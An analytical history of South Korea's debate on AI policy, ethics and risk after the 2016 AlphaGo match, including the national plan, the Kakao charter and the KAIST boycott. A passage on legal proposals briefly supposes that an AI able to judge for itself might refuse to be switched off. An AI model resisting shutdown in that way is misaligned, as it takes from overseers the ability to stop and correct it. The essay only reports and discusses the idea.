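# South Korea's debate on AI ethics and risk after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2019

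## The AlphaGo match and the first reactions in South Korea

In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London firm DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. The alarm that followed among the Korean public and politicians soon became known as the AlphaGo shock. It started a debate about artificial intelligence (AI) that lasted until the end of the decade. Koreans argued about jobs, their country's place among its rivals, and whether people would keep control of the machines they were building. By the end of 2016 the government had adopted a national plan. In 2018 foreign researchers announced a boycott of a leading Korean university over weapons research. In 2018 and 2019 public bodies, companies and a private association wrote AI ethics codes in the form of voluntary charters or sets of principles.

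### Go and the match

In Go, or *baduk* in Korean, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are few, but judging who is ahead is hard because a player cannot simply count pieces as in chess. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, says a player has roughly ten times as many options at each turn as in chess. Even strong professionals cannot calculate their way through the opening and middle game, so they rely on trained intuition. Most experts had therefore expected a program that could beat a top professional to be about a decade away, according to a memo from the University of British Columbia.

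Go is a source of cultural pride in Korea, as Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* explained to foreign readers. The country has two major cable channels devoted to it, and *Misaeng*, a web comic that became a television drama, had recently attracted new followers to the game. Lee Sedol, whom Google credited with 18 world titles, was one of the game's most celebrated players.

The match ran from 9 to 15 March. AlphaGo secured victory by winning the first three games. Lee won the fourth and lost the fifth. According to the encyclopedia entry *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, every game ended in a resignation. Google DeepMind promised the million-dollar prize to charities and Go organisations.

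### What Korea had before the match

Officials had been thinking about intelligent machines for years before the match. In March 2007 a working group of outside experts, including a science-fiction writer, produced a draft Robot Ethics Charter for the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy. The first of its seven short chapters set out the aim, a human-centred ethics that would let people and robots live and prosper together, and the second gave principles common to both. The next four covered the duties of people, robots, manufacturers and users, and the last required the government to put the charter into practice. Robots were to obey people and not harm them, and users were to respect robots as friends and not alter them illegally. The charter, which was never more than a draft, was written with physical, individually owned robots in mind, and AlphaGo, a program running on a foreign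 company's computers, did not easily fit it.

AI was on the official agenda by 2015, as a subject for specialists. The Technology Impact Assessment Committee, which examines the likely social effects of new technologies, took it up that September, six months before the match. The committee's reading, *Collected Materials on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), opened with an August 2010 paper from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that advises on digital policy, about moving "beyond the mobile age" to an age of AI.

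Two phrases came into general use with the match. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" grew out of *Industry 4.0*, a German government policy for automated factories. The World Economic Forum spread the wider phrase in January 2016 as a name for a fusion of digital, robotic and biological technologies. The Korean government preferred "intelligent information society", meaning a society that uses AI, combined with data and networks, in every field. Wisconsin's development agency told the state's exporters that "intelligence information" covered AI, connected devices, cloud computing and big data (WEDC, 2016). Koreans used the two phrases almost interchangeably, and *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) dates their spread among ordinary citizens to the match between AlphaGo and Lee.

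The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" was familiar but not well understood. In a Hyundai Research Institute survey cited by Korea Exposé, 90 percent of Korean firms knew little or nothing about it, and about 70 percent were not preparing for it. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, treats the phrase and "AlphaGo shock" as buzzwords and studies the rhetoric of the people who used them. Some of the opinion polls below include the buzzword in the question, so their results call for caution.

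### Four kinds of fear

The first feeling was humiliation. *New Scientist* reported Korean headlines such as "The 'Horrifying Evolution' of Artificial Intelligence" and quoted Jeong Ahram, the lead Go correspondent of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." *Now it's personal*, in the South China Morning Post, includes both quotations. Some in the Go world disputed the terms of the match. Yang Jae-ho, secretary-general of the Korea Baduk Association, told Kim Young-kyo (2016), in *Will the Winner of the Future Be Humanity or AI?*, that it was slightly unfair for Lee to play without knowing anything about his opponent.

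The match also raised interest in Go. Google, which had an interest in reporting good news, noted a jump in Korean sales of Go boards, and the Korea Herald also found adults and children crowding into Go academies, according to Gizmodo. The literary critic Kim Wook-dong (2016) used the match to argue for the humanities, which he thought were already half dead. Writing in the Seoul Shinmun in April, he recommended novels, music and painting, and complained of young people who knew a pop song with a punning title better than *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. He warned that unless people developed their feelings and intuition, they would remain at the level of a robot and might kneel to AlphaGo again.

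Editors and economists worried more about Korea falling behind other countries than about AI itself. The day after the last game, *The AlphaGo shock*, a JoongAng Ilbo editorial in the Korea JoongAng Daily, blamed Korea's lag on a "blind adherence" to hardware, above all memory chips, and on official prejudice against the games industry. It called for a long-term plan, a law to speed up investment in research, and schooling for an age of AI. A day earlier, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* had cited a state research-funding institute's estimate that Korean AI was 2.6 years behind that of the advanced countries. The Hyundai Research Institute's *Where Does Korea Stand in the Age of AI?* (2016), dated 14 March, described AI as a future engine of growth in which a country strong in information technology had to lead. These writers saw Lee's defeat as a foreign company's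 success and wanted Korea to develop more AI.

The Korea Press Foundation polled 1,041 people in their twenties to fifties from 18 to 21 April 2017, with a margin of error of three points. SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs*, citing the news agency Yonhap, reports that 89.9 percent believed the Fourth Industrial Revolution would shrink the job market. That was 24.3 points more than in the same survey a year before, which puts the 2016 figure at 65.6 percent. In 2017, 76.5 percent also feared for their own jobs, and 83.4 percent expected a harder job market for their children.

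The earlier poll was taken after the match, so the steepest rise in anxiety came during the following year. There was no similar televised defeat that year, but politicians and newspapers often discussed the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The match alone cannot explain the rise. Despite the fear for jobs, 82.6 percent of the 2017 sample thought the same revolution would benefit mankind. Education made some difference, with 81.1 percent of those with a high-school diploma or less feeling that their jobs were under threat, compared with 66.7 percent of those with graduate degrees.

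Economists disagreed about whether such fears were sound. Kim Se-um (2016) described the disagreement in *Labour Market Change and Responses to Technological Progress*, written for the Korea Labor Institute in June. Optimists such as David Autor expected new jobs to replace those that technology destroyed, while pessimists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee doubted that workers would again have time to adjust. They disagreed mainly about the speed of change. Kim set out to estimate how many Korean jobs were sensitive to technical change and which university subjects led to them.

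Fear of a machine that escapes human control is harder to measure. The best evidence comes from Oh and colleagues (2017), who interviewed 22 people for *Us vs. Them* about how they had experienced the match and how their views of AI had changed during it. The participants tacitly spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", a being comparable to a human, and feared it might return as a threat to human existence. Oh and colleagues called this relationship confrontational and considered it a form of technophobia. They concluded that software designers would have to study how people deal with algorithms as well as with screens and buttons.

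Twenty-two interviews can show how people reasoned, but not how many Koreans reasoned that way, and people who have just watched a contest billed as man against machine are likely to describe it as one. AlphaGo could only play Go, but the participants feared what it might become. Such fears did not depend on a Korean defeat. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reports a British survey from the same month in which 60 percent feared that AI would take over jobs and 36 percent feared that it would destroy humanity.

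For *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, Lee Soo-Sang (2017) searched the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh for the word "AI" from January 2016 to June 2017. The search returned 1,763 articles, of which 525 were actually about artificial intelligence. Lee coded 1,210 statements from those 525 articles by topic.

| Topic | Coded statements |
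|---|---|
| Uses of AI (medicine, finance, assistants and so on) | 305 |
| AlphaGo, including the later matches in China | 200 |
| Companies and their products | 180 |
| The future of jobs | 58 |
| The AlphaGo shock itself | 36 |
| Side effects, errors and misuse | 33 |
| Killer robots | 12 |

The first row includes the last, and the row on AlphaGo includes the AlphaGo shock. Uses and companies together make up 40% of all the statements, jobs about 5%, and killer robots 1%. These counts don't measure tone, and one frightening headline may stay with a reader longer than ten product notices. Still, anyone who followed AI in these two papers read far more about its commercial potential than about how it might harm them.

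### The government's answer of 17 March 2016

President Park Geun-hye met AI and software specialists two days after the last game. Yonhap's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* described the meeting as hastily arranged. The government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, then about 840 million dollars, on the AI industry by 2020. Park would also chair a new council of about 20 officials and outside experts to reform how the country spent its research money. "Korean society is ironically lucky," she said, because it had learned the importance of AI from the AlphaGo shock "before it is too late". The journal *Nature* reported the remark, and Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* brought it to a wider public.

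The centrepiece was a research institute that companies would found and the state would support. Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the internet portal Naver and the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT agreed to join. Each planned to contribute about 3 billion won, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. Their combined contribution of about 18 billion won was less than 2 percent of the sum the government had named. The science ministry (then the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning) called the institute a "pivot" for Korean AI research and promised to finance its core projects once the companies had set it up, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. By May a seventh firm had joined, and the partners had chosen a site in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The founders included no universities, although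 the country would depend on universities for its next generation of researchers.

Of the four fears, this programme addressed the fear of falling behind. None of the measures in Yonhap's account dealt with the dangers of AI or with people whose work it might take. Park did speak about employment that day, soon after unemployment among people aged 15 to 29 had reached a record 12.5 percent. Her remedies were the new industries that AI was supposed to create and a labour reform, already before parliament, that would let companies dismiss negligent or underperforming workers. She called such reform "an essential strategy for survival", but it is unlikely to have reassured people who had watched the match and feared being replaced.

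The sum was also a poor guide to how much new research would follow. In August Park's council picked AI as one of five growth engines and approved a 768 billion won project to lead the way into the intelligent information society. According to Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning, a state body that assesses research spending, ministries and companies then competed fiercely for the money. Some relabeled existing projects as AI, and others added AI to existing industries. The government had announced the money first, but Lee Dong-wook wanted it to work out what it was already spending, and on which technologies, before setting priorities.

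### How long the shock lasted

The shock wore off among Go players. Kwak collected about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary on YouTube from 2016 to 2025 and divided the decade into phases, with "shock" ending in December 2017. Kwak chose these dates, so they don't prove by themselves that the shock had ended. In the last phase, 2021 to 2025, a graph of the AI's estimate of who would win was on screen for about 98 percent of the time in a sample of television broadcasts, yet only 2.63 percent of the commentators' sentences recognisably referred to AI or its measurements. Commentators still discussed the chances of winning but often didn't say where the numbers came from. They may have come to accept the AI's judgment, or they may have seen no point in reading out a graph that viewers could see. Kwak grants that it is impossible to tell which from the transcripts.

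Lee Sedol did not adapt so easily. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* reprinted the remark for readers abroad. In a 2024 interview, he was still saying that the defeat had meant his "entire world was collapsing" (The Decoder, *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*). In a lecture in July 2026, ten years after the match, he argued that AI had widened the gap between Go players because the best players used it better (Seoul Shinmun, *Lee Sedol Ten Years after the AlphaGo Match*, 2026). His tone was drier by then, and in August he told an audience that he too had lost his job to AI and there was no need to panic (Yeon Ji-an, *I Too Lost My Job to AI*, 2026).

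Wider public opinion is harder to gauge. Four years after the match, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reported on a survey of eight countries that sorted people's own descriptions of AI by sentiment. Worry was the most common sentiment in Australia, Canada, the United States and France. South Korea was the only country where people most often described AI as useful, and many there mentioned voice assistants and home automation. Only 6 percent of South Koreans surveyed sounded excited, the lowest share of the eight countries.

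People answer differently when asked directly about work. In October 2025 the civic group Gapjil 119, which campaigns against workplace abuse, commissioned a survey of 1,000 office workers. AJP's *78% of S. Korean workers fear AI will worsen inequality* reports that 77.9 percent feared AI would deepen inequality and 48.2 percent expected it to replace their own jobs. The wording and sample differ from those of the Korea Press Foundation's 2017 poll, so the two do not form a trend, but a large majority in that poll, 85.3 percent, also expected a wider gap between rich and poor. Of the office workers, 83.3 percent wanted a stronger safety net, according to the Asia Business Daily, and 70 percent wanted the state to tax companies that profit from AI and spend the proceeds on the public. The announcement of March 2016 had included neither measure.

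## The December 2016 plan and the arguments around it

On 27 December 2016 the government's committee on information and communications strategy adopted the Mid- to Long-Term Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society, which set out tasks running to 2030. Officials had begun work on the plan in autumn 2015, before AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016.

### How the plan came about

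According to Sung and Hwang, the science ministry ran an advisory committee of officials and private experts on intelligent information technology from October to December 2015, then announced a national strategy in its January 2016 work report. The government was already funding AI research. Exobrain, a project on machines that answer questions asked in ordinary language, had started in 2013 to narrow the gap with IBM's Watson. Deep View, a project on image and video analysis, followed in 2014. Each received about 10 billion won a year, four-fifths of it from the government.

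The match and the funding announcement of 17 March came next. By April the cabinet had received a proposal for a comprehensive plan. A council of officials and private experts met in May, June and November. The government held six open seminars on the strategy from June to September, according to *Republic of Korea AI Strategy*, a summary from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University. In September a task force from several ministries took over the drafting, and in October the research institute promised in March opened. A public conference was held on 15 December, twelve days before the plan was adopted.

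Korean readers also knew the plan's phrase "fourth industrial revolution" before AlphaGo. Moon and Seol (2017), in *Evaluation of the Theory of the 4th Industrial Revolution*, point out that Ha and Choi used it as the title of a Korean book in 2015, before Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. They add that the book was a best-seller at the country's largest bookshop for a year and a half.

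Korea would probably have had some AI strategy by the end of 2016 whoever had won the match in Seoul, since governments elsewhere were also taking up AI that year. SPRi, the state's Software Policy and Research Institute, compared these national efforts. Japan set up an AI strategy council in April, China issued a three-year AI plan in May, and the White House published two reports on AI in October and a third in December. The match can more plausibly explain the Korean plan's pace and why a strategy that belonged to one ministry in January had become a whole-government strategy by December.

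The case for AlphaGo's influence is stronger on ethics. SPRi's legal study *A Proposal of the Ethical Guideline for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) traced official work on the subject back to the robot charter of 2007. Officials had hoped to present that charter at an international engineering conference. According to the study, they failed because they ran the work themselves, relied too little on experts, and never got engineers, social scientists and policymakers to work together. Work on the subject then stopped until AlphaGo revived it.

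### Twelve tasks

The plan's vision was a "human-centred intelligent information society". Under this vision, it listed twelve tasks in three groups, which Sung and Hwang reproduce.

| Group and aim | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technology: a base of world standard | Create value from data; secure the core technologies; build fast networks around data and services |
| Industry: intelligent technology in every sector | Use it early in essential state services; foster private innovation; develop intelligent medical services; digitise manufacturing |
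| Society: early response through social policy | Reform education; respond to automation and new forms of employment; strengthen the safety net; reform law and establish ethics for the coexistence of humans and machines; counter cyber threats, AI malfunction and other harmful side effects |

Under the plan, data was to be the raw material of the new economy. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub describes measures to convert public records into machine-readable formats, match firms that own data with firms that analyse it, and support businesses working with search, location, purchase and social-media data. One programme would let companies pass their customers' personal information to other companies if the customers agreed. In the technology part of the plan, privacy was therefore a condition on trade in data, and the protection it offered depended largely on what would count as agreement.

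The five social tasks were the state's first attempt since AlphaGo to deal with the fears described above. Education came first. Sung and Hwang explain the worry behind it, which is that people who cannot use intelligent technology may fall behind, as people without computer skills did before them, while the owners of robots collect the profits. Schooling can help people keep up with the technology, but it does little about who gets the profits, which is a matter of property and tax.

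The task on automation also covered "new forms of employment", meaning work outside a permanent job with one employer. Here technology may harm workers before it replaces them. Hwang Jong-Sung (2016), in *Paradigms of the Intelligent Society*, gives the example of taxi drivers. Before driverless cars take their jobs, the same technology lets anyone do the work, so the licence that protected the drivers' income loses its value. Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. Cho Sung-bae, whom Sung and Hwang quote, argued that a country with few births and an ageing population had more reason to fear a shortage of workers.

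The boldest proposal for the safety net came from Kim Yun-Myung, a lawyer at SPRi. *The Paradigm Shift of Intelligence Information Society* (Kim, 2016) suggested taxing robots that displace workers and using the money for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth. Members of both government and opposition parties had formed a group in the new National Assembly, Agenda 2050, to discuss the idea. But Swiss voters had just rejected a basic income, and Kim gave no figure for the payment and no rate for the tax. It is also hard to tell which machine has displaced which worker when a firm hires fewer people over several years. Kim's one practical suggestion was to register every robot under an identity number, which would give the tax office a list of machines but leave out software such as AlphaGo.

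The fourth task, on law and ethics, dealt most directly with how people and machines should live together. The hard cases were mostly about who is liable when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian or a trading program causes losses. Traffic law assigns fault to a driver, but Sung and Hwang note that a faulty program can cause the same accident in many cars at once, a collective failure that rules written for individual drivers do not fit. They thought society would have to agree on an answer before parliament could write it into law, and doubted that agreement was near. The first product of this task was a set of voluntary guidelines in 2018.

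The last task put cyber threats and AI malfunction under one heading, though they call for different work. Security staff can look for an intruder behind a cyber threat, but a malfunction may come from a system doing exactly what it learned from poor data. Anyone who treats malfunction as a kind of cyber threat will protect the network without checking the training data.

### Control, personhood and prejudice

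While officials drafted the plan, Korean scholars argued about what there was to fear. Hwang Jong-Sung, who had ties to the drafting as head of policy at NIA, the digital agency, published his article in June 2016.

Hwang did not expect machines to become independent actors. He argued that a machine that can learn and reason still needs people to direct it unless it is conscious of what it is doing and why, and that no existing technology could make it conscious in this way. He also cited a survey of leading AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, giving 2070 as their median date for human-level AI and 2168 as the average. Those were the dates by which respondents thought human-level AI was 90 percent likely. Their median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050, so the survey was less reassuring than Hwang took it to be.

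Hwang worried about ordinary algorithms joined together. People write programs to forecast the weather or trade shares, and other people connect them to programs in other fields and countries. In time the programs form a network that settles into patterns nobody designed, even though people designed each part. His example was the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent share prices plunging within about half an hour. As such systems spread, people intervene in them less often and understand them less, so breakdowns do more damage and people are less able to respond. Hwang concluded that "system failure" would become a ground for state action, as market failure had been before.

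This is the most convincing of the Korean arguments of 2016, because it needs no forecast about superhuman machines. It also undercuts Hwang's own reassurance. The trading programs were not conscious, yet nobody was directing them during those minutes, so it is a mistake to wait for machines to become conscious before worrying about control. Hwang left out the more hopeful part of the example. An automatic five-second pause, built into the futures market in advance, helped to stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses soon afterwards. It is less clear whether a power grid or a hospital could be paused with so little disruption.

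Kim looked further ahead, arguing that law is slow and that AI may at some point pass a "singularity", beyond which it improves itself faster than people can follow. A legislature that waited until then would be too late, so Kim argued that the discussion had to begin immediately and had to include whether a machine could take the place of a person in the law.

Under existing Korean law, a robot could not hold rights or duties. The Civil Code gives these to living people and to legal persons such as companies, while a robot is a thing that its owner may use, profit from or dispose of. Kim cited a 2004 case in which the Ulsan District Court refused to let a salamander be a party to a lawsuit because the law gave no ground for treating a part of nature as a litigant. Responsibility for an accident therefore lay with whoever used or held the machine. Kim accepted this for machines without self-awareness,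 but thought that lawmakers might one day decide otherwise. As a halfway model, Kim proposed the legal treatment of animals, which people must protect to some extent but which have no duties in return.

Kim also asked what a court could do with a robot that broke the law. Detaining it seemed pointless to Kim, and a fine more sensible, but a robot that owns nothing cannot pay a fine. Either its owner would pay, which is close to what the law already provided, or the law would have to let robots own property, a difficult step that would have to come before any trial. Kim also proposed a shutdown switch, but recognized that a machine able to judge for itself might refuse to be switched off. The switch would therefore work best on machines without that ability, which need it least.

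The case for starting early is sound, since parliaments do take years, but that does not mean anyone could usefully draft the rules. Kim conceded that nobody could predict how AI would develop, so the drafters of a statute on the rights of an unknown machine would have to guess at the facts on which those rights depend. Moon and Seol complained that many futurists leave time out of their accounts and go straight from a technology to its effects on society. Kim gives no date for the singularity, so legislators cannot use it to decide whether to act this year or in twenty years.

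Han Sang-ki, who ran a social computing consultancy, wrote *Social Issues and Ethical Problems of Artificial Intelligence Technology* for a Korean engineering society in September 2016. The paper began with harms that had already happened. Even if a bank never asks about race or birthplace, a program that decides on its loans can infer much the same information from an applicant's address, friends and purchases, and refuse the same people. Nobody involved sees any discrimination, because the bank wants only to limit its risk and the programmer intends no harm. Han recommended regularly inspecting programs and their data, with outside experts taking part and the findings open to view.

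Han also reviewed attempts to build morality into the machine instead, and was not hopeful. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being, but a robot that obeyed them would need to foresee every consequence of its acts. A robot that chose its acts by adding up the happiness they would produce would have the same problem. A robot that learned from human behaviour would not need written rules, but people disagree with one another and even contradict themselves. Han cites a set of surveys of about 2,000 people in which 76 percent favoured a self-driving car that would sacrifice one life to save ten, but half would not buy such a car.

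On safety, Han returned to the role of people. A driver had died in Florida in May 2016 when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the sky. Tesla had told drivers to stay alert, but many read newspapers or fell asleep. Han's view that a human must always keep final control was common among experts, but the Tesla driver had final control and it did not save him. Such control offers little protection if people stop watching a machine because it has a good record. Han did point to researchers working on a "big red button" for interrupting a learning machine that keeps doing something dangerous. They at least treat Kim's problem with the switch as an engineering problem.

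Nearly all of Han's cases were American, and the article does not measure bias in any Korean system, so it is weaker evidence about Korea in 2016. But the mechanism does not depend on the country, and Han's forecast was modest. Han expected discrimination against some people, antisocial behaviour and misuse, but no catastrophe for the time being. Han also expected people to read intentions into machines, as viewers in a 1944 psychology experiment had read jealousy and fear into moving triangles. The interviewees who saw AlphaGo as an "other" had responded to it in a similar way.

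### Too early to regulate?

None of this persuaded the government to write binding rules. Officials feared that intervening before the technology had matured would stifle innovation, and some scholars wanted them to go further and deregulate. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Policy review on the analysis and development direction of the induction measures*, noted that the Swiss bank UBS had ranked Korea only 25th in the world for readiness for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and called for bold, preemptive deregulation and incentives for private firms.

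In a legal study published in June 2017, SPRi took a middle position. It judged that it was too early in the technology's development for binding regulation, and that machines should not yet have rights or duties of their own, though it left the possibility open. AI ethics therefore had to apply to people, so SPRi drafted about twenty articles for researchers, designers, manufacturers, managers and users, to protect human dignity and safety. Because nobody could enforce these articles, it wanted a national AI ethics committee and smaller committees inside institutions to support them.

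SPRi recommended its guidelines to industry as well. It argued that American engineers had won public trust through their professional code and so kept their freedom to work. It said Korean AI developers could do the same, and investors would know what to expect. Even if that is right, it gives a firm a reason to sign a code but no particular reason to follow it once doing so costs money. The proposed committees would matter only if they could inspect a company's files or stop a project, and without a statute they would need the company's consent to do either.

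The officials' argument is strongest against Kim's more distant proposals. A law on robot personhood in 2017 would not have settled any question a court had to decide, and it might have let manufacturers shift blame onto their products. The argument is much weaker against Han's cases. A duty to test a loan program for discrimination does not require a prediction about future machines, and an applicant wrongly refused loses just as much when the technology is new. Officials also did not say what would make regulation timely. "Too early" is a reasonable judgment when it comes with a condition for reconsidering, such as a number of accidents or the use of AI in certain public decisions, but without one, regulation can be postponed indefinitely.

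A law on AI could also be a law to promote it, so the debate was not simply between supporters and opponents of legislation. Sung and Hwang thought new legislation urgent, partly because earlier Korean statutes had spurred new technologies. Their list of legal tasks included an act to support the industry and the removal of rules that hindered it. Parliament was already discussing a framework act for the intelligent information society in 2017, but such an act came only in June 2020, as Act No. 17344. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) administers the act, which contains an article on basic principles.

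### What the critics found missing

Sung and Hwang welcomed the plan as a whole, but their first objection was to the term "fourth industrial revolution". Speakers had already announced one in 1948 for atomic energy, in 1955 for electronics, and in the 1970s for computers. They wrote that a policy goal cannot be vague the way a catchphrase can, and President Park's government had already caused confusion with the slogans "creative economy" and "Government 3.0". In 2017 the Hyundai Research Institute reported similar worries that people who did not agree on what the revolution was could hardly agree on a policy for it. Calling the change an industrial revolution naturally leads people to think first of factories, and the term's vagueness lets officials count almost any project towards the goal. Four years later Asia Business Daily's *Will the Intelligent Information Society Remain Just a Slogan?*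 noted that the phrase had become rarer in the news but maintained that its effect on the country had been too large to dismiss.

Sung and Hwang also found that the plan overlooked how AI would change the government itself. Public offices were already beginning to use it. The Gangnam district of Seoul had a chatbot for parking complaints, and the city of Daegu had one for passport questions. A chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours would only be a nuisance, but using a program to decide on benefits would raise the question of who is responsible for the decision. Sung and Hwang wanted the government to prepare for that question before its offices came to rely on such programs.

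Their third criticism concerned culture, meaning whether people would understand and accept the change. They argued that a handful of technical officials could not bring it about alone. They warned that engineers who lead the planning come to see slow laws and ignorant citizens as the problem, and try to hurry both along. The critics wanted formal channels through which people could weigh the benefits against the harms. The government could cite its six open seminars in reply, but the published timeline does not show that any task changed as a result of them.

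Scholars also paid little attention to labour. Moon and Seol searched a Korean academic database for articles with the industrial revolution in their titles and found 392 by the end of August 2017: two from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 323 from the first eight months of 2017. Industry accounted for 26.3 percent of the articles, society for 24.5, education for 19.1, technology for 15.8 and policy for 10.7. Labour and employment accounted for 3.6 percent, or about fourteen articles, while nine in ten Koreans told pollsters that the revolution would shrink the job market.

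The figure comes from a search of titles for one phrase, so it misses articles that used other terms, including those by Hwang, Kim and Han. Some of the work on education was presumably about preparing people for different jobs. Even so, researchers who produced 323 articles in eight months could have written more than a few on the public's chief worry. Moon and Seol suspected that the excitement came from a poor understanding of the digital economy. They noted that information technology had grown to 28 percent of Korea's output, and proposed that anyone announcing a new revolution should say when the new technologies would reach the same share.

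The plan broadly supports the charge that Korean policy put promotion before prevention. Seven of its twelve tasks served technology and industry, three dealt with schooling, work and welfare, and only the last two dealt with how AI systems behave and fail. The number of tasks does not show how money was divided, and the government did not ignore AI malfunction, which it listed among the tasks. But the industrial side had funding from March 2016 and a research institute from October, while the ethics side had a task and, six months after the plan, a non-binding draft.

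Parliament had also impeached President Park, the plan's patron, on 9 December, less than three weeks before the plan was adopted. Under her successor, Moon Jae-in, the government set up the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017 to continue the work. The new government's response plan, which Japan's trade-promotion agency JETRO published in Japanese, opened with slow growth and youth unemployment, and acknowledged the criticism that economic growth had become disconnected from people's quality of life. But its chapter on projects for applying intelligent technology ran to 21 pages, while the chapter on adapting to social change ran to five.

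## The KAIST boycott and the ethics guidelines of 2018

The 2016 plan had made AI ethics a task for the state, but Kakao, which runs the country's leading messaging app, announced an Algorithm Ethics Charter on 31 January 2018, before the science ministry issued its guidelines. The Center for Research Ethics Information calls the charter the first in Korean industry. Foreign researchers then threatened to boycott KAIST, a Korean university, over its work on military AI. The ministry's guidelines followed in June.

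### Kakao's charter

The original charter had five articles, which the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, a government body, reprinted in a briefing for companies in January 2019. Kakao promised to:

1. keep all its work on algorithms within the ethics of society, and so pursue the benefit and happiness of humankind;
2. guard against intentional social discrimination in the results;
3. collect, analyse and use training data according to social ethics;
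4. manage its algorithms strictly, so that nobody can damage or influence them at will;
5. explain them to users in good faith, as far as this does not harm the company's competitiveness.

According to the commission, Kakao wrote the charter around four worries: developers who build in their own prejudices, private records that end up in training data, algorithms that escape control, and workings that outsiders cannot see. In the article on control, Kakao promised to keep people from tampering with its algorithms, which only loosely addresses people's fear of a malicious algorithm that nobody could stop.

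These worries drew on American examples. One program had greatly overestimated how often Black offenders would commit further crimes, and Stanford researchers had used dating-site photographs to infer people's sexual orientation. Kakao also had commercial reasons. Customers would not choose an assistant that gave worse answers than a person, and a firm that released a faulty system could face lawsuits and heavy losses. *Safety Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Policy Responses* (Yang, 2018) summarises Kakao's own account, which was about social responsibility and the need for an internal standard.

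Because the second article includes the word "intentional", Kakao's promise does not cover the unintended discrimination by loan programs that Han Sang-ki had warned of in 2016. The English version that Yang prints omits the word, and in it Kakao undertakes to "ensure that algorithms shall not generate biased results", a much broader promise that hardly any company could keep.

Kakao later added three articles to its algorithm ethics charter, on embracing technology in 2019, protecting children and young people in 2020, and privacy in 2022 (Kakao, 2024). In the privacy article, the company committed to upholding privacy principles throughout the design and operation of services that use algorithms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter*. Although private records in training data had been among the original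 worries, the charter had no article that named privacy for its first four years.

Yang thought the charter declared a direction and offered few concrete measures, but valued it as a starting point for discussion in the industry. The charter's five articles include none of what Han, writing in the commission's briefing, said a company would need beyond principles: a committee to review products before launch, a way to check training data for bias, a process for enforcing the principles on staff, and a channel for users to report problems.

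### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February, three weeks after Kakao's announcement, the state-run university KAIST opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence in partnership with Hanwha Systems, a military electronics and weapons firm that is part of the Hanwha conglomerate. According to Park Jae-hyuk's Korea Times report *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (2018), the two announced in a press release that they were joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, spoke of combining AI with existing "weapons systems".

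Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott of the whole university by more than fifty other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join any project with it until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for this assurance and not received it. According to Fortune (2018), the range of universities the signatories came from could give the boycott a real impact.

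The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would let armies fight faster and on a larger scale than ever, and that despots and terrorists could use them against civilians. They thought such weapons would be hard to get rid of once they existed, but pointed out that states had banned blinding lasers. The timing added to the pressure, because government experts were due to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva that April, and 22 countries had already called for a ban.

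KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied at once. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he said he was "saddened" by the threat and that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity, including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The phrase "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" came from the letter. He said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST would educate researchers and give advice.

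Walsh at first said that Shin had left some questions unanswered, and told reporters he had heard of four autonomous weapons projects, one of them a submarine. But the signatories soon accepted Shin's assurance and "rescinded the action", as Walsh announced in Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. According to Yang, the boycott lasted a week.

The boycott won a public promise, but there is little sign that it changed the research. Park Jae-hyuk lists the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aviation training and object tracking. Shin's quoted list omits object tracking and has logistics in place of the command system. Software that tracks objects in camera images can help find a missing swimmer or aim a gun, depending on what someone later connects it to. KAIST could therefore keep the literal terms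 of its promise while its partner built the weapon. The signatories also never defined "meaningful human control", and Shin's assurance did not provide for outside checks.

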